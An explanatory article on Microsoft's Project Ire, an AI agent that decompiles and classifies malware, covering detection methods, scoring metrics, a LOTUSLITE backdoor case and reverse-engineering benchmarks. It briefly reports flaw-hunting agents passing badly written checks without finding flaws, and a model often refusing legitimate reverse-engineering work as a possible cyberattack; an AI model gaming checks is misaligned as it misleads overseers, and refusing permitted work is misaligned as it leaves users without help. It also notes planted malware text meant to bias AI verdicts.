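# Project Ire: Microsoft's AI agent for reverse-engineering and classifying malware

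## What Project Ire is and the problem it was built for

Project Ire is a prototype AI agent that examines a computer program and decides, without human help, whether it is malicious. Microsoft Research, Microsoft Defender Research (Defender is the company's family of security products) and Microsoft Discovery & Quantum built it. Microsoft announced it on 5 August 2025 in *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale*, which describes a system in which large language models call software-analysis tools, read the output and reach a verdict. Ire is given no information about where a file came from or what it is for. Nearly all public information about the system comes from Microsoft.

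Some of the people behind Ire had worked on automated security for a decade. Mike Walker, who co-wrote the announcement, earlier led the Cyber Grand Challenge for DARPA, the US military's research agency. The two-year, $58 million contest was to build machines that attack and defend software on their own. In the 2016 final, according to Microsoft's profile of Walker, the machines exploited unknown flaws and wrote patches without human control. At Microsoft, Walker went on to Project Freta, a prototype that inspects the memory of cloud computers for signs of intrusion. Microsoft's staff profile of Brian Caswell names Caswell as architect and development lead of both Freta and Ire, and lists the DARPA contest among Caswell's earlier projects. Microsoft also says that Ire shares a "collaborative and agentic foundation" with GraphRAG, which turns a body of text into a graph of linked facts for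 a language model to search, and Microsoft Discovery, a platform of AI agents for scientific research. Microsoft gives no detail of what the three projects have in common.

### How antivirus products recognise malware

Most programs reach users as binaries, the machine code a computer runs, without the source code the programmers wrote. An antivirus product has to judge the binary, and the method that takes the least work is to check whether anyone has seen it before. The product computes a hash, a short digest of the whole file, and looks it up in a list of known malware hashes. A match almost certainly means the files are identical, so false alarms are rare. But *Measuring and Explaining the Effects of Android App Transformations in Online Malware* (2025) notes that even a minor alteration produces a drastically different hash. Some vendors therefore hash a file in chunks, so that a lightly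 edited copy still resembles the original.

A signature is a characteristic run of bytes in the malware, and the scanner searches every file for it. Unlike a hash of the whole file, it can still match when other parts of the file change. *Metamorphism* (2026), a mathematical treatment of the subject, puts the requirement at sixteen unique bytes. Scanners can still detect an encrypted virus this way because it must carry a readable decryptor, which can serve as the signature. Polymorphic viruses vary the decryptor too, so scanners run the code in an emulator. Metamorphic viruses rewrite their whole body each time they copy themselves, leaving fewer than sixteen constant bytes to search for.

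Products can also watch what a program does when it runs. This works on malware that nobody has catalogued, but *FDM* (2026), a framework for choosing detection methods, warns that watching programs run uses more computing resources and may raise more false alarms, since legitimate software sometimes behaves suspiciously. Some malware can also evade this method by recognising that it is running in a virtual machine and changing its behaviour, according to *Comparative Analysis of Hash-based Malware Clustering via K-Means* (2025).

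Another approach is to train a classifier on many labelled files and let it find the features that separate malware from the rest. Aonzo, Han and colleagues, in *Humans vs. Machines in Malware Classification*, trained two such models on 21,944 reports, half of them on malware. Each report listed a file's static properties and its behaviour in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running suspect programs. Both models did about as well as an average human expert, but the feature they ranked highest was the section of a file that holds icons, menus and similar resources, which the human participants almost never consulted. When the researchers gave the models only the features that experts had used, accuracy fell below random guessing. Such a model may be picking up incidental marks of past malware, which an attacker can change without changing what the program does.

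Commercial products combine these methods, but there is still generally a delay between the release of new malware and its identification, as Microsoft acknowledges in its public guide to how it classifies software.

A 2026 case shows how a variant of known malware can escape detection. Security firms that analyse malware usually publish indicators of compromise, which are traces such as file hashes or server addresses that other defenders can search for. Acronis had done this for LOTUSLITE, a Windows backdoor. Microsoft's *Ire identifies another LOTUSLITE specimen* describes a variant that had the same pattern of behaviour but none of the published indicators. It installed itself in a different folder under a different name, and it marked its messages to the attackers' server with a different code. On 28 May 2026, only one of the 72 security vendors on VirusTotal, a site that runs many scanners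 on the same file, flagged it. A week later, seven of 70 did. Microsoft found this single sample by searching for files that behaved like LOTUSLITE, so it is weak evidence of how often such variants escape detection.

### What a human reverse engineer does

When automatic methods can't classify a file, a person has to reverse-engineer it, which means working out what the binary does without its source code. The main tool is a decompiler, which turns machine code back into approximate, readable source code. The result is usually hard to read because compilation removes comments and most variable and function names, and malware authors add further obstacles. They "pack" the program, so that its real code appears only when it runs, or they obfuscate its logic. They also add anti-debugging checks, which hinder anyone trying to step through the program with analysis tools.

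In *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes*, Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2019) asked 16 reverse engineers to re-enact a recent job while the researchers watched and questioned them. Not all the jobs concerned malware, but the engineers followed a similar process. They first get an overview of the program, then scan the functions that look most informative. From the scan they form hypotheses, which they test by running the code or reading it closely. The answers raise new questions, and they return to scanning until they meet their goal. Experience matters throughout. For example, an experienced engineer who sees a request for a secure random number next to some bit-shifting assumes the code is cryptography without reading it line by line.

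The participants had spent from several hours to weeks on the programs they demonstrated. Votipka and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people needed an average of 39 minutes to answer common malware-analysis questions about snippets of fewer than 150 decompiled lines. *Malware analysis assisted by AI with R2AI* (2025) estimates that analyzing three whole samples of Linux malware would take an unaided person three to four days for the first, four to five for the second and five to six for the third. These are practitioners' guesses after the fact, and the paper allows for an error of a day.

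Some verdicts take much less time. Aonzo and colleagues cite earlier research in which professional analysts often classified a file in under 30 seconds from a summary of its properties and behaviour. Microsoft's project page, *Project Ire*, by contrast, describes full reverse engineering as "slow, expensive, expert work". Aonzo and colleagues put the intake of a typical antivirus company at more than 350,000 suspicious programs a day. If one in a hundred needed three days of an expert's time, each day's intake would require more than 10,500 working days.

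Microsoft also writes that its analysts suffer from alert fatigue and that it has no easy way to compare how different people judge threats over time. The announcement contains no measurements of this. Aonzo and colleagues provide some indirect evidence of inconsistency from an online game in which 72 novices and 38 experts classified 20 files. Players started with a blank report on each file and used points to reveal sets of features. On harmless files, the novices made more mistakes, while the experts looked at many more features before deciding, because calling a file harmless means ruling out every sign of bad intent. But the players read sandbox reports rather than code, and the differences were between novices and experts, so the study doesn't show whether two experienced reverse engineers at Microsoft would disagree about the same binary.

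### Why no program can check the verdict

Microsoft's central point is that malware classification has been hard to automate because it "lacks a computable validator", meaning a program that can check whether an answer is right. When a validator exists, even an unreliable AI system is useful, because it can make many guesses and the validator will reject the wrong ones.

Microsoft's announcement links to a Black Hat talk about the search for security flaws, a field where software can check an agent's claims. Dolan-Gavitt (2025), in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, described how the security company XBOW does this for its flaw-hunting agents. Language models that were simply asked whether a flaw was real produced very many false alarms, so XBOW demands evidence and checks it with ordinary, non-AI code. Its engineers might plant a hard-to-guess string in a part of a server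 that no outsider should be able to read, so that an agent can prove it found a way in by returning the string. If an agent claims that it can slip commands into a website's database, the checking program asks for one request that makes the database pause for one second and another that makes it pause for five, then sends both and times the replies.

Nothing comparable exists for malice. Running a program can show that it opens a connection or shuts down another process, but many legitimate programs do these things too. One of the harmless files in Aonzo and colleagues' game was TeamViewer, which lets people control a computer remotely. Microsoft's list of malware types defines a backdoor by the same capability. The difference is who holds the controls and whether the machine's owner agreed, and an analyst may not be able to determine either from the instructions in the file. Protections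 against reverse engineering are also ambiguous, because malware writers use them to delay analysts and commercial developers use them to deter copying. An analyst has to gather evidence until one explanation is much more plausible than the other, while an opponent is trying to mislead them.

The contrast with flaw-hunting is real, but less sharp than Microsoft's wording suggests. Dolan-Gavitt lists kinds of flaw that are inherently hard to validate automatically, such as errors in an application's business rules. Retrieving a planted string doesn't always prove a flaw either, because some home storage devices let users read any file by design, so the check still depends on what the designers intended. Agents also learned to pass badly written checks without finding a flaw. Still, many kinds of flaw have a good check, while the last resort for judging malice is expert opinion. This affects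 evaluation as well as daily work, because a test of a malware classifier can only compare its verdicts with labels that ultimately rest on human judgement.

Those judgements follow criteria that Microsoft publishes. According to Help Net Security's *Project Ire*, Ire applies the same criteria to sort a file into one of four categories:

- Malware compromises the user's security, for example by stealing passwords or locking the device for ransom.
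- A potentially unwanted application is a nuisance or a risk, such as a program that injects advertisements into web pages. Microsoft does not count it as malware.
- Tampering software lowers the overall security of a device, for instance by disabling the antivirus product.
- Benign software is what remains when the analysis finds no threat.

Distinguishing malware from potentially unwanted applications takes judgement. Software that tries to evade security products can be classed as a potentially unwanted application, while an "obfuscator", a program that hides its code and purpose, is a type of malware. Ire's final report gives a verdict of either malicious or benign, but Microsoft's announcement includes no rule for classifying an application that is merely unwanted.

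### How to score a malware classifier

With two possible verdicts and two possible truths, there are four outcomes. A true positive is a malicious file that the system flags, and a false positive is a benign file that it flags by mistake. A true negative is a benign file that it lets pass, and a false negative is a malicious file that it misses. Writing TP, FP, TN and FN for the number of files in each group, the usual measures are:

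- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged files that really are malicious.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of all malicious files that the system flags.
- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of benign files that the system wrongly flags.

Take an invented batch of 1,000 files, of which 100 are malicious:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 60 | 40 | 100 |
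| Benign | 20 | 880 | 900 |

Precision is 60/80, or 75%. Recall is 60/100, or 60%. The false positive rate is 20/900, about 2.2%. A system can score well on precision and badly on recall, or the reverse. If it flags only the most obvious case in the batch, its precision is 100% and its recall is 1%. Help Net Security confused the two measures in its report on Ire, presenting a precision figure as the share of malicious files the system had caught.

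Precision also depends on how common malware is among the files. If the same system, with the same recall and false positive rate, receives 1,000 files of which only 10 are malicious, it catches 6 of them and wrongly flags 22 of the 990 benign ones. Its precision drops from 75% to about 21%. Dolan-Gavitt made the point at Black Hat with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. A precision figure from a test batch therefore applies to daily use only if malware is about as common there as in the batch.

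## How Ire gets from a file to a verdict

Ire starts with only the file. It first builds an overview, then reads selected functions more closely, which is roughly the order Votipka and colleagues observed in human reverse engineers. Microsoft's announcement covers the whole process in three short paragraphs and reports only one error during it, so most of the weak points below are general to the techniques rather than known faults of Ire.

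Microsoft has not named the language models. Help Net Security reported only that the prototype used "a variety of advanced language models" from Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's cloud platform for AI models. Without the names, outsiders can't tell how closely the system behind the June 2026 case resembles the one Microsoft tested in 2025. Microsoft also hasn't published what an analysis costs or how long it takes, and Ire can relieve overloaded experts only if both figures are low enough.

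### Triage and the control flow graph

In triage, automated tools identify the raw file's type, its structure and the areas that look worth examining. On Windows, for example, they need to distinguish an ordinary program, which runs by itself, from a DLL, a library of code that another program loads. If the file is packed, the tools may detect little more than the routine that unpacks the program, and the areas they pick out may have nothing to do with what the program does.

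Next, the system rebuilds the control flow graph, which maps the program's blocks of code and the jumps between them. If a program looks for an antivirus product and shuts it down when it finds one, the graph has a block for the search with two arrows leaving it, one to the shutdown code and one to the code that follows it.

Microsoft names two open-source frameworks for this step, Ghidra and angr. Ghidra is a reverse-engineering suite released by the US National Security Agency. It divides machine code into functions and includes a decompiler. Like Ghidra, angr can rebuild the graph. It can also work out which inputs would lead a program to a given block by treating the unknown inputs as symbols in an equation. Microsoft credits angr to Emotion Labs, a company it worked with throughout Ire's development. Microsoft doesn't explain how Ire divides the work between the two frameworks, or whether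 Ire uses angr's equation-solving.

The graph is the basis of what Microsoft calls Ire's "memory model" and guides the rest of the analysis. Microsoft doesn't explain how in its announcement, but presumably Ire attaches its findings to places in the graph and follows the connections to choose what to read next.

A graph built this way has gaps wherever a program computes its next destination only while running. *MustangPanda New Backdoor LotusLite*, by the pseudonymous analyst 0x3obad, analyzes a build of the LOTUSLITE backdoor with this property. The backdoor stores the names of the Windows functions it needs in encrypted form and looks them up after it starts. A tool that only reads the file shows a call to an unknown address instead of, say, a request to create a file. 0x3obad worked out the encryption and recovered the names. If Ire's tools and model fail to do the same, the later steps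 have to work around the missing information.

### Reading the functions

The language model then picks a function, calls a tool through an API, reads the result and writes a summary before moving on to another function. Its tools include several decompilers, a search tool for technical documentation, and custom and open-source programs. Using more than one decompiler helps because each makes mistakes that another's translation of the same code may expose.

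Ire can also use sandboxes built on Project Freta, the memory-inspection prototype. They run a program and examine its memory, where a packed program will usually have unpacked its real code, while a decompiler works only from the file on disk. That makes the sandboxes the natural remedy for the packing problem at triage. Microsoft hasn't described a verdict that depended on them, though, and the evidence it quotes in its three written-up cases comes from reading code.

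The excerpts of Ire's output that Microsoft published in 2025 refer to functions by names such as "TerminateProcessesByNameSubstring_1400010f4". Compilation normally removes such names, so this one is probably a label that Ire supplied, followed by the function's address. These labels make a large program much easier to follow, but each one is an interpretation. If a label is wrong, the model may encounter it again whenever another function calls the mislabelled one.

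The model can also select the wrong functions to analyse. A program may contain thousands, and Ire summarises only those it identifies as important. If the malicious code is in a function that Ire never opens, no later check of the evidence will find it. Microsoft hasn't disclosed how Ire determines when it has analysed enough of the code.

### The chain of evidence, the validator and the report

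Every result from the loop goes into the chain of evidence, a log that connects the verdict to particular functions. A security team can use the log to review a verdict, and Ire's developers can use it to trace the source of an error. Mike Walker told Help Net Security that a detailed audit trail was critical. He also said that in several cases Ire's reasoning had contradicted a human expert's and turned out to be correct. The article gives no details of these cases and no count of disagreements in which the human was right.

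Reviewers can use the log to trace a claim back to the code. If they doubt that a function ends other processes, for example, they can go to its address and read it. But a claim in the log isn't necessarily true. Mistaken summaries appear in the same form as accurate ones, so someone has to check the code to tell them apart.

The validator checks the claims in Ire's report against the chain of evidence, drawing on statements by the malware reverse engineers on the Ire team. In the announcement, Microsoft describes it as a tool that Ire "can invoke". On the project page, as of August 2026, Microsoft describes it as a built-in check on the final report and writes that Ire should prove what it can, flag what is suspicious and "stop at the evidence boundary rather than overclaim".

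Microsoft hasn't explained what the expert statements look like, how many there are, or whether a language model or ordinary code makes the comparison. If a language model does, it may miss the same things as the model that wrote the report. Since no program can test for malice itself, the validator mainly checks consistency. If the model misreads a function, logs the misreading and repeats it in the report, the claim will match the log, and only a relevant expert statement could expose the error.

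The final report contains an evidence section, summaries of all the functions Ire examined, other technical details and a verdict of malicious or benign. Microsoft has not published a score or threshold that shows how Ire weighs the findings. The verdict can be wrong even when every finding is correct, because legitimate programs can behave in the same ways as malware.

### Two reports from 2025

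Microsoft illustrates the validator with a file it calls KillAV, a tool for disabling antivirus software. Ire found one function that registers the names of security products' processes and another that ends running processes with matching names. It also found a function that checks a stored value and, under certain conditions, triggers software interrupts (instructions that break off the program's normal flow). Ire took this for a defence against debugging, but the validator marked the claim as unsupported. In the published report, the defence remains a possibility that Ire could not fully validate "against expert statements".

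The team later fixed the problem by updating the decompiler rules, which suggests that the error began at least partly when the decompiler translated the machine code, before the model interpreted it. Microsoft doesn't say what the function did. One of the two interrupts in the report is the standard way for a Windows program to stop immediately after detecting corrupted memory, and compilers routinely insert it, so the function may have been ordinary.

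The validator lowered the confidence of a wrong claim, and people corrected the cause of the error. The verdict did not depend on that claim, because the code that shut down antivirus products was sufficient evidence. Microsoft chose this example and has published no figures on how many false claims the validator catches or how many true ones it marks as unsupported.

The other report concerns a rootkit, malware that hides deep in the operating system. Ire found code that interferes with the Windows shell, redirects other programs and makes web requests, but noted that it could not determine the purpose of some functions that communicate with device drivers. Microsoft's summary lists "web-based command and control" among the features Ire identified, while the report describes only web requests that "could be leveraged for" that purpose.

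### The LOTUSLITE run of June 2026

The fullest public example of Ire's work is its analysis of a variant of LOTUSLITE, a backdoor that Acronis (2026) first reported on 15 January. According to IT Brief New Zealand's account of the findings, the attackers distributed an archive whose file names referred to the United States and Venezuela. The archive held a hidden DLL and a renamed but legitimate program from a music-streaming service. When the victim opened the program, it loaded the DLL, which was the backdoor. This technique, called DLL sideloading, runs malicious code inside a program that looks trustworthy. Acronis attributed the campaign with "moderate confidence" to Mustang Panda, an espionage group that 0x3obad and others link to the Chinese state.

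Acronis described a second variant in April. The Hacker News' *Mustang Panda's New LOTUSLITE Variant Targets India Banks, South Korea Policy Circles* (2026) quotes Acronis researchers as saying that the new version still had the features of a spying tool and showed no sign of a financial motive.

On 12 June 2026, Microsoft published its own case, the variant that nearly every VirusTotal scanner had missed. Staff gave Ire the file without context and allowed it only the decompiler-based tools, so Ire never ran the program. Ire classified the file as "malicious" after a single analysis run. Microsoft posted Ire's full report on GitHub.

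Microsoft says Ire worked out how the malware installs itself, restarts and communicates. The DLL copies itself, along with the program that loaded it, to a new folder, then adds a registry entry so that Windows starts that program at the next logon. It exchanges messages in a custom format with the attackers' server, using an encrypted web connection disguised as traffic to Google and Microsoft services. Ire identified the layout of these messages and the numbers that represent commands. The commands let a remote operator run instructions on the computer, list directories, and handle and upload files.

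0x3obad's analysis of another LOTUSLITE build allows a rough comparison with human work, though the builds differ and Ire had only the DLL. The analysis covers the same topics, with a message layout, a list of eight commands and the method of restarting. It also gives the address of the attackers' server, which Microsoft's post does not give for its sample. The address comes from the program that loads the DLL, not the DLL itself, so 0x3obad emulated the loader's checks to obtain it. An analysis limited to decompiling a single file may be unable to recover this kind of information.

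Microsoft's staff supplied some of the interpretation. Their explanation of the installation routine depends on the file being a DLL, for which they cite VirusTotal's record. Someone who took the file for an ordinary program could easily misread which file the routine copies. The post doesn't mention whether Ire's triage identified the type correctly. The DLL also exports a long list of functions whose names refer to banks and QR codes. Staff suggested that the attackers had reused the shell of a banking software kit so that a host program could reach the backdoor through any of these names. Acronis had identified the function that started its own sample, but Ire did not name an equivalent in its report.

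#### A misleading name and a planted one

One function in the file writes the registry entry that restarts the malware. Its name, "nf_unRegisterDriver", and nearby names referring to NetFilter instead suggest software that intercepts network traffic through a driver, deep in the operating system. Ire flagged the names as suspicious but explicitly did not claim that the program intercepts traffic. Microsoft emphasizes this point most, pointing out that a less thorough agent might have reported the interception as fact, and defenders would then have written detection rules for something that may not exist.

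This is the restraint Microsoft promises on the project page. It mattered more here than in the KillAV case because the misleading name was in the malware itself. It's unclear from the post whether the validator was involved.

The file also contains the unencrypted text "BelievemeIamMustang-Panda". Microsoft reports that Ire "declines to attribute" the malware and describes only its behaviour. It's hard to know how much credit Ire deserves for this, since its task is to decide whether a file is malicious, and the post doesn't explain how it treated the text. Microsoft's staff also left open who wrote the malware. They noted that the text could be a developer's leftover, a boast or a deliberate plant, and that such text can bias an AI's verdict.

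#### How much the case can show

Ire described code without seeing it run. *Validating detection rules against live malware with AI* (Botelho, 2026) illustrates the risk with a different system. Botelho, an engineer at the security company LimaCharlie, had Anthropic's Claude write eight detection rules from static analysis, which means studying a program without running it. Four of the rules failed to fire when live malware ran in a sandbox. Claude investigated and revised them, and all eight worked in the next test. Writing detection rules is a different task from giving a verdict, but both can depend on predicting what code will do. Microsoft could check Ire's description against Acronis's published analysis, but no such analysis would exist for truly new malware.

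Staff went looking for a file that behaved like LOTUSLITE, so they had good reason to believe it was malicious before Ire analyzed it. Success on one such file doesn't show how often Ire would miss other malicious files or label a harmless program malicious.

Microsoft calls the run "blind" and reports that Ire had no data on the file's origin and no prompt from an analyst. Zeltser (2026), in *AI-Assisted Malware Analysis Tips*, recommends hiding earlier reports from an AI agent because it may reuse their conclusions. Acronis's first report had been public for more than four months, and Microsoft hasn't disclosed when the training data for Ire's models ends, so the models may have been trained on that report. But Ire never named LOTUSLITE, which makes it less likely that it was repeating published findings.

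The sample was also less novel than the post implies. Microsoft compares it only with the January specimen and lists the value that marks its messages (the "magic," in programmers' slang) as one of the differences, but the April variant uses the same value. Hive Pro's *LOTUSLITE v1.1*, a security vendor's summary of Acronis's second report, gives that value and recommends looking for it in network traffic. SOC Prime's *Same packet, different magic* (2026) had relayed the Acronis report on 22 April, five weeks before Microsoft picked up its file. The hash of Microsoft's file is not among the six that Hive Pro lists, so a search by hash would still have missed it. The statement that Microsoft's sample shared none of the known indicators is therefore true only of those in Acronis's January report. This weakens the claim of novelty but doesn't affect Ire's description of the code.

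The post contradicts itself about who recognised the malware family. One sentence credits Ire with having "correctly identified this sample as part of the same family". Near the end, the post states that the name LOTUSLITE appears nowhere in Ire's report or chain of evidence and that "the family mapping is ours, after the fact". In this second account, Ire described the behaviour and people matched it to LOTUSLITE. That account is more credible because it is more specific and fits a system that outputs a verdict of malicious or benign.

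The number of VirusTotal engines that flagged the file rose from one to seven between 28 May and 4 June. Microsoft names CrowdStrike, SentinelOne and four other vendors that still missed it on 4 June. The counts don't show whether those vendors' products would have stopped the malware on a customer's computer, because the results come from scans of the file and several of the products also monitor programs as they run. Microsoft's own engine began flagging the file that week, but Microsoft doesn't say in the post whether Ire's verdict prompted the change.

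## What the two published tests show

Microsoft has published error rates for Ire from two tests, both in the August 2025 announcement. In the first, Ire classified Windows drivers already known to be malicious or benign. In the second, it analyzed the hard-target files, which Microsoft's automated systems had failed to classify.

| | Driver test | Hard-target test |
|---|---|---|
| Number of files | Not published | Nearly 4,000 |
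| Files classified correctly | 90% | Not published |
| Precision | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Recall | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| False positive rate | 2% | 4% |

### The driver test

A driver is a program that lets the operating system control hardware. Many drivers run with the operating system's privileges, so attackers use them to get around security products. Microsoft took its malicious samples from Living off the Land Drivers, a public database of drivers that attackers have used in this way, and its benign samples from Windows Update.

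Ire caught 83% of the malicious drivers and wrongly flagged 2% of the benign ones. The published rates imply that roughly half the drivers were malicious. If a share *m* was malicious, Ire classified 0.83*m* + 0.98(1 − *m*) of the drivers correctly, which equals the published 0.90 when *m* is about 0.53.

The main doubt about this test is whether the language models' training data included information about some of the drivers. Security researchers write about malicious drivers, and a model trained on such articles might recognise a driver from its text or behaviour. Microsoft doesn't say whether it checked for this. Its announcement links to a public list of the malicious samples' hashes on GitHub, but a hash alone would be little help to a model reading decompiled code.

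Familiarity can make reverse engineering much easier. Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026), in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, gave two OpenAI models the binary of a compression program and asked them to write a matching decompressor. When the program was a publicly available compressor with about 200 changed lines, both models solved all eight versions, for two or three dollars each. When it was a large compressor that the researchers had written and never released, the newer model solved seven of the eight versions and the older one three, at about nine to fourteen times the cost. Some of that gap may be due to the program being more complicated, but the experiment shows why a score on public files can overstate how well a system handles unknown ones.

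Microsoft's choice of drivers may also have made the test easier. The benign ones all came from one trusted source, and Ire can read the text inside these files, which often names a well-known hardware maker. Because Microsoft used only drivers already known to be malicious or benign, the test probably contained few of the ambiguous programs that take up analysts' time.

### The hard-target test

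Ire analysed the hard-target files without human help while they were waiting for expert reverse engineers. Microsoft says the files were all created after the training cutoff of Ire's language models, and that none of its other automated tools could classify them at the time. The models therefore can't have memorised these files. Their training data may still have included older malware from the same families, since attackers often modify existing programs instead of writing new ones.

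Ire's precision was 0.89, its recall 0.26 and its false positive rate 4%. Microsoft called the overall performance "moderate". It didn't publish the number of files behind each rate, but the three rates and the total are enough to estimate them:

1. Precision of 0.89 means 11 false alarms for every 89 correct flags, or about 0.124 false alarms per catch.
2. Ire caught 26% of the malicious files, so the number of false alarms was about 0.124 × 0.26, or 3.2%, of the number of malicious files.
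3. Those false alarms were also 4% of the benign files. There were therefore about 0.8 benign files for every malicious one.
4. In a batch of 4,000, that makes about 2,220 malicious files and 1,780 benign ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 577 | 1,640 | 2,220 |
| Benign | 71 | 1,710 | 1,780 |
| Total | 650 | 3,350 | 4,000 |

These estimates come from rounded figures, so some rows and columns don't add up exactly. About 55% of the files were malicious, but because the published rates are rounded, the share could be anywhere from 50% to 60%.

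By this estimate, Ire classified about 57% of the files correctly. A rule that called every file malicious would have been right about 55% of the time. Rounding alone could put Ire anywhere from 11 points ahead of that rule to 7 points behind it, so the difference means little. Accuracy is a poor summary of this test because it gives every error the same weight. The rule would have mislabeled all 1,780 harmless files as malicious, while Ire mislabeled about 71.

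All these figures depend on the labels Microsoft treated as correct when it scored Ire's verdicts. Microsoft doesn't explain who supplied the labels or how, although the files were in line for expert review. Microsoft's Mike Walker mentioned cases in which Ire was right and an expert was wrong, and some of these may come from this test. If 20 of the 71 apparent false alarms were really malware, precision would rise from 0.89 to 0.92. The labels could also err in Ire's favour, for instance if the experts read its reports before deciding.

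Labels from established antivirus products would not have solved this problem. VirusTotal (2025) reported that its AI tool, Code Insight, had cleared 30 files that Microsoft's antivirus engine flagged as malicious. A manual review also found them benign, and Microsoft confirmed the errors and corrected its signatures.

### How much a verdict was worth

About 55% of the hard-target files were malicious. Among the files Ire flagged, the share was 89%, and among those it called benign, it was still 49% (about 1,640 of 3,350). A security team could reasonably have acted on a flag, but releasing a file because Ire had called it benign would have been reckless.

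The flags were still useful, because no other automated tool at Microsoft could classify these files. Without Ire, every malicious file it caught would have had to wait for a person to review it. Experts could also have used the flags to decide what to examine first, since about 577 of the 650 flagged files were malicious, compared with about 360 in a random selection of the same size.

The saving in expert time was more limited. Even if the experts had accepted every flag without checking it, they would still have had to fully review about five-sixths of the files.

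Microsoft doesn't say why Ire missed so much. It may have analysed a program fully and classified it as harmless, or it may have failed to get past the program's defences and found nothing suspicious in the part it could read. Ire's verdict is benign in both cases. A third verdict of "undetermined" for the second kind of file would have shown the experts where they were still needed.

Recall fell from 0.83 in the driver test to 0.26 in the hard-target test, but the drop doesn't show how much recognition helped Ire with the drivers, because the files differed in several ways. The hard-target files were newer. They were also harder to classify, because Microsoft's other tools had already dealt with the easily identified malware, and they may have included many kinds of program besides drivers. Microsoft hasn't published a breakdown that would separate the effects of these differences. Rarer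 malware doesn't explain the drop in precision, since about half the files in each test were malicious.

### What happens when malware is rarer

Few collections of files are half malware. Suppose that Ire received 10,000 files of which 1%, or 100, were malicious, and that it made errors at the same rates as in the tests:

| Error rates taken from | Malware caught | Malware missed | False alarms | Precision |
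|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver test | 83 | 17 | 198 | 0.30 |
| Hard-target test | 26 | 74 | 396 | 0.06 |

Seven in ten flags would be wrong at the rates from the driver test, and about fifteen in sixteen at those from the hard-target test. For at least half the flags to be right, malware would have to make up about 2.4% of the files at the driver test's rates and about 13% at the hard-target test's.

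This is only an illustration, because the error rates would change as well. An ordinary collection contains many simple programs that are easy to clear, so Ire might wrongly flag far fewer than 4% of the benign files. It would also contain more obvious malware, which should raise recall. But it might include many remote-control tools or copy-protected programs, which could cause more false alarms. Finding the actual error rates would require a test on the files that Ire is meant to handle.

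Microsoft could avoid much of the problem by using Ire only on files that its other tools can't classify. If malware is as common among those files as it was in the hard-target test, the precision of 0.89 is a reasonable guide. If Microsoft ran Ire on every new program that reached its customers' computers, that figure would be badly misleading.

### Misreadings in the press

SecurityWeek, like Help Net Security, mistook Ire's precision for the share of malware it had caught. It reported that in the hard-target test Ire "correctly flagged 9 out of 10 malicious files as malicious", and in the next sentence that Ire detected only about a quarter of all malware. The first statement contradicts the second, because it would mean that Ire caught about 2,000 of the 2,220 malicious files. Ire caught about 577, and nine in ten of the files it flagged were malicious.

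The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils Project Ire, an AI system that automatically detects malware* made a similar mistake with the driver test. It said Ire identified 90% of the malware, but the correct figure is 83%. Ire классified 90% of all drivers, malicious and benign, correctly. For the hard-target test, the article gave the precision of 89% but omitted the low recall, which is the system's main weakness. ITPro's *Microsoft quietly launched an AI agent that can detect and reverse engineer* explained both measures correctly.

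### How the figures have aged

As of August 2026, Microsoft lists the precision and recall from the driver test on its project page as results of "early tests". It doesn't mention the hard-target test, which is the better guide to how Ire handles unfamiliar malware. The LOTUSLITE report of June 2026 covers a single file and adds no error rates. The published figures therefore describe a system built on language models from before August 2025, and models have since become much better at reverse engineering.

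*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how well AI models could analyse malware around the time of Ire's tests. The researchers, from Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, ran Windows malware in a sandbox and used a language model to help write 609 multiple-choice questions about the resulting reports. Each question had up to ten options and could have several correct answers, and a model scored only if it chose exactly the right set. The models got between 23% and 34% of the questions right, compared with about 0.6% for random guessing. Models trained to reason at length before answering had a smaller advantage over the others than they do in mathematics and coding.

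These scores aren't comparable to Ire's recall of 26%, although the numbers are similar. The models in CyberSOCEval read reports of how a program had behaved, and had no decompiler or other tools to investigate it. All the samples were malicious, so the models didn't have to decide whether a program was malware, and the test couldn't measure false alarms. Deason and colleagues warn against using a score to predict how a system would perform in daily use.

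SRE-Bench, built by Spence and colleagues, is closer to Ire's work because the AI agents start from a binary and use tools such as Ghidra and angr. Reverse engineers spent more than 5,000 hours writing 19 programs, which remain private so that no model can train on them. They compiled the programs in different ways and added protections against analysis, producing 262 binaries with six tasks each. An agent solves a binary only if it completes all six tasks.

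The public test used the models as ordinary customers get them, with the companies' cyber safeguards on, and the researchers limited each run to 500 model steps and six hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved ten of the 262 binaries. Its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 80 of the 254 on which it produced a gradable result, or 31.5%. GPT-6 Astra, the next major model, solved 149 of 181, or 82.3%. Astra had fewer gradable results mainly because it often refused the work as a possible cyberattack. If every ungraded binary counts as a failure, it solved 57% of all 262. Such refusals would matter to anyone building a malware-analysis agent on a commercial model.

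The companies also tested their models internally without those restrictions. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the binaries on a single attempt, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 82.1%. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the same 88.0% and lists 55.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic co-wrote the paper, but ordinary code, not the companies' judgement, determined whether an answer was correct.

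Protections against analysis used to be a much greater obstacle. In the public test, they cut the average score of GPT-5.6 Sol from 4.69 tasks out of six to 2.50, and that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 from 5.33 to 0.32. They lowered GPT-6 Astra's average by only 0.10. Malware authors use similar defences, so a version of Ire built on a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra might analyse many programs that Ire could not in 2025.

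An agent that does well on SRE-Bench would not necessarily classify files correctly as malware or harmless. Four of the SRE-Bench programs are harmless imitations of malware, and the agent has to write a tool that undoes their effects without damaging the user's own files. GPT-6 Astra averaged 5.72 of the six tasks on these programs, GPT-5.6 Sol 2.06 and the other six models less than half a task. Writing the tool requires understanding the code in detail, probably in more detail than classifying the program would. But the test presents these programs as malware, so the agent never has to decide whether a remote-control tool is a backdoor or a legitimate product, and it can't raise a false alarm about a harmless program.

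| Test | What the AI receives | What it must produce | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ire, hard-target files (Microsoft, 2025) | A binary and analysis tools | A verdict of malicious or benign | Precision 0.89, recall 0.26 |
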